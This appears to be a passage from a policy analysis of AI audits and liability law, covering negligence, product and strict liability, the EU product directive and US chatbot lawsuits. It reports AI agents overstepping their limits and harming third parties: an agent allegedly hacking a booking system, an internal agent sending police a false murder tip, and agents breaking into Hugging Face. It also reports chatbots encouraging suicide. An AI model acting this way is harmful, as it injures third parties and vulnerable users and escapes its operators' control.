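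The best argument for a single federal law is that AI models cross state lines and fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow. So far the cost is modest, because the three states share most of their definitions and a developer that meets the 72-hour deadline also meets California's. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so their rules already reach every large developer. All three states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of their own, but the Illinois bill required that standard to include comparable outside audits. Overriding the state laws before passing a federal one would leave only developers' voluntary promises in place.

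### The case for and against compulsory audits

American legislators have repeatedly considered requiring audits of frontier developers, but the requirements were dropped or vetoed. California's SB 1047 would have required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. An early draft of SB 53 included annual audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law did not. New York removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act.

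Opponents worry most about false assurance. A clean report from a weak audit can be worse than no report, because customers and officials relax and the company can cite it in court. Gujarat's pollution auditors show that a mandate alone doesn't produce honest findings, and New York City's experience shows that it may not even produce audits. Illinois has avoided some of these mistakes by defining more clearly who is covered and by limiting financial ties, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The law also doesn't provide for anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work, as the independent engineers did in Gujarat.

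Cost is a weaker objection for companies this large, because even a $5 million audit would be at most 1% of a covered developer's annual revenue. Experts who can test a frontier model are scarcer than money. If they have to check whether a company updated its framework on time, they have less time to look for dangerous behaviour.

Supporters reply that the alternative is to rely on companies' goodwill, which is least dependable when they have the most to hide. OpenAI let investigators in after the Hugging Face break-in but limited what they could examine. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group that supports audits, told Mission Local that the investigators did a good job but that their report barely covered OpenAI's organisational failures. Arnold and Llerena add that under a voluntary system, companies that disclose more attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. Compulsory audits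 remove that disadvantage, since silent companies have to open their files too.

The supporters have the better argument about the largest developers, if someone other than the company can check the auditors. Illinois could add that check before its audits begin in 2028 by paying a second team to redo part of each audit.

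## How liability law applies to an AI developer

Fines under laws such as SB 53 go to the government, so a person injured by an AI system has to sue for compensation. In the United States, the rules for such lawsuits come mainly from each state's past court decisions, few of which involve AI. Ramakrishnan finds in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Claimants also rely on product liability, and some reformers want developers to be strictly liable for the worst harms.

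### What a negligence claim requires

A claimant has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage that courts compensate. The man in the methotrexate example, who took a weekly drug every day for nine days, would have to prove all four.

Duty would probably be the easiest element of negligence to prove. Companies generally owe a duty of care to people they could foreseeably injure, and a developer can foresee that a wrong dose will poison somebody. But the duty covers financial loss or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan points out that existing negligence law may give no claim to a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent, or to a child who suffers severe distress from sexualised conversations with a chatbot, even if the developer was careless. He wants courts to extend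 the duty of care to the release of AI agents whose actions would be torts or crimes if a person committed them.

To prove breach, the man has to show that the developer did less than a reasonably careful company would have. The January spreadsheet would help him because it shows that staff saw the wrong doses and gave them low priority. Breach is harder to prove while norms for AI safety are still emerging, according to the law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The developer might argue that its competitors do no better, but following industry practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most other tugs had none either.

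The AI's behaviour is sometimes enough evidence of negligence. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that a court could reasonably infer fault from a self-driving car running a red light, without examining its data. Ramakrishnan would apply similar reasoning to a chatbot that clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide. A jury could then find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. He expects most such claimants could find that evidence anyway, but the cost of looking for it lowers the settlements they can get and may stop some from suing. Giving a daily schedule for a weekly drug would probably count as a clear malfunction, but a reasonable diagnosis that turned out to be wrong would not.

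The man must also show that the developer's carelessness caused his injury. He would fail if he had misread the label before he asked the chatbot. He could also fail if the repair a careful developer would have made in January would have prevented only 40% of the wrong answers, because he would probably have received the wrong answer anyway. Ayanian explains in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. A cause can be substantial without being the only one, which matters when a chatbot's user was already ill or depressed.

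If a patient is injured after following a chatbot's dangerous answer about medication, his hospital bills, lost wages and pain all count as damage. Another patient who got the same answer but avoided injury by checking with a pharmacist would have no claim. The developer therefore pays nothing for most of its chatbot's dangerous mistakes, because most don't injure anyone.

### When leaving out a safeguard is negligent

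Reasonable care does not mean taking every possible precaution. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. A precaution is required when its cost is below the expected harm it prevents:

*B* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the chances of harm without and with it, and *L* is the size of the harm.

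Suppose a $2 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 1%. The expected harm would fall from $5 million to $1 million. That $4 million reduction is twice the safeguard's cost, so omitting the safeguard is negligent.

The developer may still omit the safeguard. If only 30% of victims would win their cases, the safeguard reduces the developer's expected liability by 30% of $4 million, or $1.2 million. That is less than the safeguard's $2 million cost, so a developer that considered only its own money would leave it out.

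This calculation assumes that the firm would also compensate victims who won lawsuits over harm that happened despite the safeguard. If courts applied the negligence rule perfectly, a firm with the safeguard would owe nothing, because it had taken reasonable care. Installing the safeguard would then save it 30% of the full $5 million, or $1.5 million, which is still less than the safeguard costs. The threat of lawsuits alone would justify the expense only if at least 40% of victims won. Courts could also make up the difference by awarding successful claimants more than their losses, as they sometimes do through punitive damages.

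Judges and juries rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, and in AI cases they would seldom have reliable numbers. Outside testing can help by estimating how often a model fails and how much a safeguard reduces those failures.

### Product liability and the question of what counts as a product

A claimant who cannot prove carelessness may be able to prove that the AI system was a defective product. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one kettle from a good batch. A design defect is in the design itself, so it affects every unit. A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning.

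Courts mainly judge a design by asking either whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. The alternative-design test is hard to apply to language models because, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes, nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming. But a claimant can propose adding a safeguard instead of redesigning the model. The man with arthritis could propose a filter that recognises questions about methotrexate and adds that the usual arthritis dose is weekly. His expert could then test the filter by putting the developer's 400 medication questions to the chatbot with and without it.

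For a failure-to-warn claim, he would have to show that a proper warning would have prevented his injury. A general notice that AI can make mistakes might not be adequate if the developer knew of this specific error. The developer would probably respond that the medicine's label gave the correct dose and that he had ignored it.

All of these claims depend on the chatbot being a product. If it is a service, the claimant normally has to prove negligence. Ayanian writes that courts have typically viewed software as a service, and Ramakrishnan found no state court that had clearly settled the question. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a software-based service. A federal court in Florida allowed product claims over a chatbot app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

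Product liability generally covers things that a company sells or distributes. Ramakrishnan notes that even if courts ruled that AI models are products, product liability would not cover models used only inside a company or stolen from it, or many open-source releases. It would therefore not cover the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### What strict liability removes from the case

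American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains however careful people are. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) compares the proposals for strict liability for AI to the rule that makes a tiger's owner responsible for anyone it hurts.

If this rule applied to the methotrexate chatbot, the man wouldn't need the spreadsheet or an expert on safe AI design, but he would still have to prove that the chatbot's answer caused his injury. Product liability law often helps plaintiffs less than its reputation suggests, because in many states a court judging a design or a warning considers whether a safer one was reasonable, which is close to asking whether the company was careless.

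In the safeguard example, suppose that victims no longer had to prove carelessness, and that this raised the share who win from 30% to 60%. The safeguard would then save the firm $2.4 million in expected liability, so the firm would buy it.

The table compares the main kinds of claim.

| | Negligence | US product liability | Strict liability for dangerous activities | EU product directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
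| What the claimant proves, besides causation and damage | A duty of care and a failure to meet it | A product with a defect | An activity that courts or legislators class as abnormally dangerous | A defect, which courts sometimes presume |
| Does reasonable care protect the company? | Yes | Often, in design and warning cases | No | No |
| Does it cover a model used only by the developer's staff? | Yes | Usually not | Possibly | Usually not |
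| Does it cover money lost without injury or property damage? | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | No |

### Dividing blame between developer, deployer and user

Several parties may contribute to an injury. In the methotrexate example, the developer supplied a model with a known fault, the deployer used it to give medical advice, and the patient ignored the label on his medication. In most American states a jury can divide the fault in percentages. If the jury set damages at $100,000 and put 50% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the deployer and 20% on the patient, the patient could recover $80,000. Some states would let him collect the full $80,000 from either company, which could then recover the other's share. Others would make each company pay only its own share.

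Developers often supply only one part of a finished product. Rinkerman (2026) explains in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* that the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The maker can also be liable for a sound component if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into a product and that integration made the product defective. A developer that helped the deployer write the health chatbot's instructions would therefore be more exposed to liability than one that only rented out its model.

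Ramakrishnan describes a developer that licenses a sound model to a university, which carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. He thinks the university may be liable if a patient is misdiagnosed as a result, but the developer would not be unless it had reason to distrust the university. Lior argues that frontier developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, though companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

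Developers and deployers can also agree by contract which of them bears liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026) complains that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or repair the model. Such a contract generally can't stop an injured third party from suing the developer, but it may require the deployer to reimburse the developer.

Courts are cautious about blaming a supplier for a customer's deliberate wrongdoing. For example, they have held that car dealers don't have to check whether buyers have a driving licence. But a supplier can be liable for negligent entrustment if it hands something dangerous to someone it has reason to know can't be trusted with it. In a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, a victim's family is trying to apply this rule to OpenAI, which could have suspended the gunman's account.

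### Harm that nobody intended or ordered

AI agents can do things that no person intended but that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. Kahn reports that one of Anthropic's internal agents sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The company apparently discovered this only months later, when it searched its logs.

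Offences such as fraud, hacking and false reporting generally depend on what a person knew or intended. The Australian wanted a place in the class but may not have intended a break-in. Nobody at Anthropic is reported to have known about the murder tip when the agent sent it. The agent is not a legal person, so a court can't convict it or order it to pay.

If a human assistant hacked a booking system on the job, the assistant would be liable, and the employer might be too. An employer's liability normally depends on the employee having committed a tort, and an AI agent cannot commit one. Some scholars think courts should be able to treat the agent as if it were an employee. A court would then have to decide what a reasonable agent would have done, and whether to compare the agent with a careful person or with other AI models.

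Negligence avoids most of this difficulty because it concerns the company's own conduct. In the Hugging Face case, a court could ask whether OpenAI was careless in how it isolated and monitored its agents. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI took nearly a week after the breach to realise it was responsible, which suggests poor monitoring. Damage would be harder to prove because the agents took data but injured nobody.

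A 2025 California law bars defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but the claimant still has to prove every part of the case. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

All of these rules need a defendant. Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that company liability doesn't cover agents with no owner. If someone started an agent on anonymously rented servers and then abandoned it, its victims might find nobody to sue.

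### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) establishes that software, including AI systems, is a product and treats its developers as manufacturers. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

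Liability is strict, but an injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. The directive makes this easier by letting a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, once the person has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. This matters more in Europe than in the United States, because many European countries have nothing like American discovery.

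Courts must also presume some facts in the claimant's favour. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) lists three situations in which courts presume a defect: the company failed to disclose evidence as ordered, the product broke mandatory safety requirements, or an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Courts presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.

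A further presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. According to Chambers, a legal publisher, somebody injured by an AI system should not have to explain exactly how it works. The law firm Bird & Bird points out that the company can rebut any of these presumptions. In the methotrexate case, the developer could try to show that the patient was already taking the drug daily before he used the chatbot.

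A company can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. This could be important for AI models, whose faults often surprise their makers. But a developer generally can't escape liability by showing that a fault first appeared in an update it controlled.

The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. Hugging Face could not have claimed under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for example, leaves its customers to bear such losses.

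### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which could have covered losses outside the product rules. It would have required courts to presume a causal link in some cases and let them order disclosure about high-risk AI systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive. The Commission also said it saw no prospect of agreement.

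The attacks by AI agents revived the argument in October 2026, when Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted the rules to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when developers' experiments cause harm. He is right about compensation, because a fine under the AI Act doesn't pay a business whose systems an agent has damaged. The business would have to rely on national law, which varies by country.

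### Proposals in the United States

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that claimants would have four years to sue and that the bill would cover harm that happened before it became law, which could raise constitutional objections.

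According to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, the bill would let a claimant win by proving that the developer failed to use reasonable care in design, gave inadequate warnings, broke an express promise about the product, or sold something defective and unreasonably dangerous. Some claims would therefore still require proof of carelessness. The bill's main advantage is that it would settle nationwide whether AI is a product or a service. It would also restrict unfair contract terms that waive liability, and override state law only where the two conflict.

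The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. A federal tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026), updated in June, listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. After the agent attacks, several senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability, as Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports.

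Developers also disagree with one another about liability. In April 2026, Munis reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing bills on liability for AI catastrophes (*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). According to Stanciuc, Sam Altman has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### The argument over strict liability for frontier developers

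Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, argues that advanced AI already resembles blasting or handling nuclear waste. Developers themselves say that their models are getting better at hacking and that their safeguards remain imperfect, so some danger persists even when everyone is careful. Strict liability would make developers pay for the resulting harm even if they had taken reasonable care, so juries wouldn't have to interpret the latest research to decide what reasonable care was.

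He admits that courts might not agree, because they have traditionally reserved this rule for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage. Courts also tend not to apply it to activities in common use. More than a billion people use AI, but only a few companies train frontier models, so the outcome would depend largely on whether a court considered the use of AI or the training of frontier models. Calo thinks courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers, so legislators would probably have to do it.

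The Future of Life Institute published a model bill on strict liability in July 2026. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) would limit strict liability to the most powerful systems and to catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, focuses on harm to third parties, who never chose to use the product. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he also proposes letting people sue over disasters that were nearly catastrophic, so that developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

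Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause, although they can't charge for all the good. Suppose an AI diagnosis tool earns its maker $600,000 a year after the cost of reasonable safeguards, and the remaining expected harm is $1 million a year. Paying for all of that harm would cost the maker $400,000 a year more than it earns, so it would withdraw the tool. That would be the right outcome if nobody else benefited. But if patients gained $5 million a year in better health beyond what they paid, withdrawing the tool would leave the public much worse off. Under negligence, the maker would owe nothing for the remaining harm and would keep selling the tool.

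He also gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a student learns to hack and steals cryptocurrency. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft. He adds that developers would struggle to foresee or insure against every misuse by customers, because people can use these models for almost anything.

Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push developers into their customers' markets. A company that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them or monitor who uses them, so it would take on an open-ended risk. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to compete with them, for example by running its own medical chatbot.

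These objections are convincing against strict liability for every harm involving AI, but less so against a narrow rule. When a developer's own agents break into another company's systems, the victim has not benefited from the model and could do little to control it, and no customer's misuse could explain the harm. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would help many of the same victims by letting a jury infer carelessness from the attack. But if the developer took every reasonable precaution and the attack happened anyway, the victim would bear the loss under negligence, whereas strict liability would make the developer pay for it, up to what it could afford.

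Negligence and strict liability also give developers different reasons to investigate their own models. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits can discourage companies from looking for risks and disclosing them, because the results may be used as evidence. The spreadsheet of dosing errors would be most damaging in a negligence case, where the developer's knowledge matters. Under strict liability that knowledge would matter less, and the developer would save money by finding the fault early. But the spreadsheet could still help a patient prove that the chatbot caused his injury, so the developer would have some reason not to keep it.

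## Lawsuits over chatbot harm and what courts have decided

American judges have begun to apply these rules to chatbots, but most of their rulings so far decide only whether a case can continue. A company that is sued usually asks the judge to dismiss the case at the start. The judge then assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether the law would provide a remedy. A claimant who gets past this stage hasn't proved anything yet but can demand the company's documents.

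### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had used Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. Judge Anne Conway set out the allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. According to Garcia, Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and became attached to a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He grew withdrawn and gave up basketball. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after the character asked him to "come home".

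Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, blaming the app's design as well as what its characters said. The characters imitated human habits such as stuttering, and many insisted they were real people. The app didn't verify users' ages, and until August 2024 it was rated suitable for 12-year-olds. In May 2025 Conway let most of the claims go ahead but dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

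The company argued that its users had a right to receive what the characters wrote, and Judge Conway agreed that it could assert its users' rights. But she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage", because the company had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining how they were alike. She could have changed her mind after seeing the evidence. Some headlines overstated this decision. The full title of AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* refers to arguments "that AI chatbots have free speech rights", but nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot itself, as the law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*.

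Her product liability ruling was also limited. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the passage, which treats the app as a product when claims arise from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could therefore sue over the missing age check, but not over a dangerous idea a character expressed.

Conway kept Google in the case too. The founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google later supplied computing power to their new company, and in August 2024 it rehired them as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Conway held that if Garcia's allegations were true, Google could be liable for supplying a component and for knowingly helping to distribute a defective product. Goldman worries that the order could make any developer that supplies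 a model for other companies' apps strictly liable for the harm those apps do. That could happen if other courts read the order broadly, but Conway relied on an unusually close relationship between the companies. She wrote that supplying publicly available technology alone would not have made Google a component supplier.

A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free-speech group FIRE urged the court to allow an immediate appeal. In January 2026, before a trial or any appeal ruling, the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. No court decided whether the app caused Sewell's death or whether its output was speech.

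### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother and gave him information about suicide methods. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility. It responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms by getting around its safeguards. Much of both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot that recommends a helpline can still give dangerous information in its next reply.

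In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated the Raines' suit with 11 others. The allegations include that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Most of the people involved were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that the motion for coordination described eight of the cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that the family of the 23-year-old, Zane Shamblin, blames his mental illness and suicide on ChatGPT's upgrade to the GPT-4o model.

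Because the cases are coordinated, one judge, Ethan Schulman, is in charge of preparing them all for trial, but each claimant keeps a separate claim. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Schulman's ruling on that question could affect all 33 suits, though it wouldn't bind judges elsewhere. No jury appears to have reached a verdict in any of them.

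A newer suit shows how hard it may be to apply Conway's distinction between design and ideas. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT steered conversations towards dark philosophical themes and described the Roman thinker Seneca as dying in "classic Stoic fashion". Under Conway's order, that remark would be excluded from a product claim because it is an idea, while a missing age check would be a design fault. The father also complains that ChatGPT did not end the conversation when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. Ending a conversation is a feature of the software, but judging when this one should have ended requires reading what Mathias and ChatGPT wrote.

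Goldman considers Conway's distinction illusory for this reason, and adds that a developer's design choices are a form of expression. His objection is strong for faults like the one in the Habib case, but weaker for features that work the same way whatever the chatbot is discussing, such as parental time limits.

### Florida and eight other states

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026. Florida Daily reports that he later widened it to possible crimes after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. In September, Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal suggests that he doubts existing law is enough.

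His separate civil suit, filed on 1 June, accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while hiding serious risks. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit combines consumer-protection claims with others such as negligence and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted 50,000 children's accounts as one violation each, the maximum penalty would be $500 million.

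OpenAI moved the suit to federal court. In September a federal judge sent it back, ruling that she had no jurisdiction over the state's consumer claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). After three months, the only question resolved was which court would hear the case. Uthmeier then asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. It would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). No court appears to have granted it. An injunction could make outside checks compulsory for OpenAI without a new law.

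Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that OpenAI deceived parents and other customers by telling them ChatGPT was safe when it knew otherwise. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and California's November suit over the Hugging Face break-in also concerns agents.

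States that sue for deception avoid some of the problems that families face. A state doesn't usually have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, only that the company misled consumers. It can also rely on OpenAI's advertising and safety pages, for which the company is plainly responsible. But families still have to bring their own suits to be compensated.

### When a user attacks somebody else

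In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate and hers sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions that people were conspiring against him. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause his estate's case because of the similar case in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, and Courthouse News reports that he accused the company of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law". He was ruling on whether the two cases could run in parallel, so the decision is little evidence of whether OpenAI is liable.

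OpenAI has also asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University shooting. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence, but there are exceptions. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises that a patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable care to protect that person.

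That exception is hard to apply to a company when its software, not its staff, read the conversation. The argument that the company did not know is weaker in the case of the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because OpenAI had banned the attacker's account over violent content months earlier. It did not tell the police at the time, and victims' families have sued. But under a broad duty to report users, a company with a billion weekly users that wrongly flagged one in a million of them each week would send police 1,000 false reports a week.

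### A defamation case OpenAI won

In May 2025, two days before Conway's order, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the group. The suit had nothing to do with him. The journalist soon realised the answer was wrong and never published it.

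The judge gave three separate reasons for rejecting Walters's claim. First, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him about errors and he had the real document. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors, and he offered no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done. Because he was a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk, and he had not done so. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss, and he had never asked for a correction.

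Unlike Conway's order, this ruling came after both sides had gathered evidence. It concerns one statement that one sceptical reader saw, so it doesn't help OpenAI much against a family whose child believed the chatbot. But its point about warnings could help the developer in cases like the methotrexate one.

### Whether Section 230 covers text a chatbot writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from liability as the publisher of information provided by another person or company. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Meta. A company loses this protection for content it helped to create.

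A developer could argue that a chatbot only rearranges what others have provided, because the model learned from text that other people wrote and answers users' requests. Search engines also select and shorten other people's words, and courts have usually protected them. This argument is strongest when a chatbot quotes a web page. If the health chatbot had copied a daily methotrexate schedule word for word from a clinic's website, the clinic would be the source of the error.

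Usually, though, a chatbot composes sentences that nobody has written before. No clinic or user provided the daily schedule in the original example, so the developer's model at least helped create it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said it doesn't protect generative AI. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that Section 230 might not cover AI-written content.

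The better reading of Section 230 is that it does not protect companies from liability for what their chatbots write, but no appeals court appears to have decided the question. The defendants in *Garcia* relied mainly on the First Amendment and on the argument that the app was not a product, and OpenAI won *Walters* on grounds other than Section 230. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations of other people's videos could count as TikTok's own speech, and so fall outside Section 230. That reasoning should apply even more strongly to a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot writes them itself.

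### Whether the First Amendment protects it

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech, and a court's award of damages counts as government action. Character Technologies argued that judges have long dismissed suits blaming media companies for suicides and killings, according to AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors*. The company's examples included suits over an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons, Courthouse News reports. Courts feared that writers and musicians would censor themselves if they had to pay damages whenever a vulnerable person reacted badly.

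The same reasoning has protected publishers from liability for factual mistakes. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a published guide to wild mushrooms. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy. A developer could argue that a chatbot's mistake about a drug dose should be treated the same way. But the court suggested that aeronautical charts are different because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot that works out a dosing schedule for a particular patient may resemble a chart more than a book.

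The argument against First Amendment protection is that nobody chose the chatbot's words, because a developer, unlike an author, cannot know what its model will tell a particular user. In a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether decisions a company leaves to AI still express a human view. Conway drew on that opinion. Goldman replies that Barrett's opinion isn't the law and that words strung together are speech by definition. He also criticises Conway for ignoring a federal ruling in Illinois that rejected claims over the game platform Roblox partly on First Amendment grounds.

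Goldman is probably right that generated text is speech for at least some purposes. Otherwise a state could fine a developer because its chatbot had criticised the governor. But developers can still be liable for some speech, such as fraud and defamation. Walters lost under ordinary defamation rules, not because ChatGPT's output was immune from suit. It is harder to decide how much protection a private conversation with a child deserves when the company designed the software to keep the child talking.

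The Florida State University shooting litigation may produce the next ruling. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of a man killed there has asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's free speech defence.

### What the verdicts against Meta and YouTube suggest

Two juries ruled against social media companies in March 2026. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. They awarded her $6 million and assigned 70% of it to Meta. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer-protection law. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August. Bernard and Hendrix see many of the same claims in the October suits against OpenAI.

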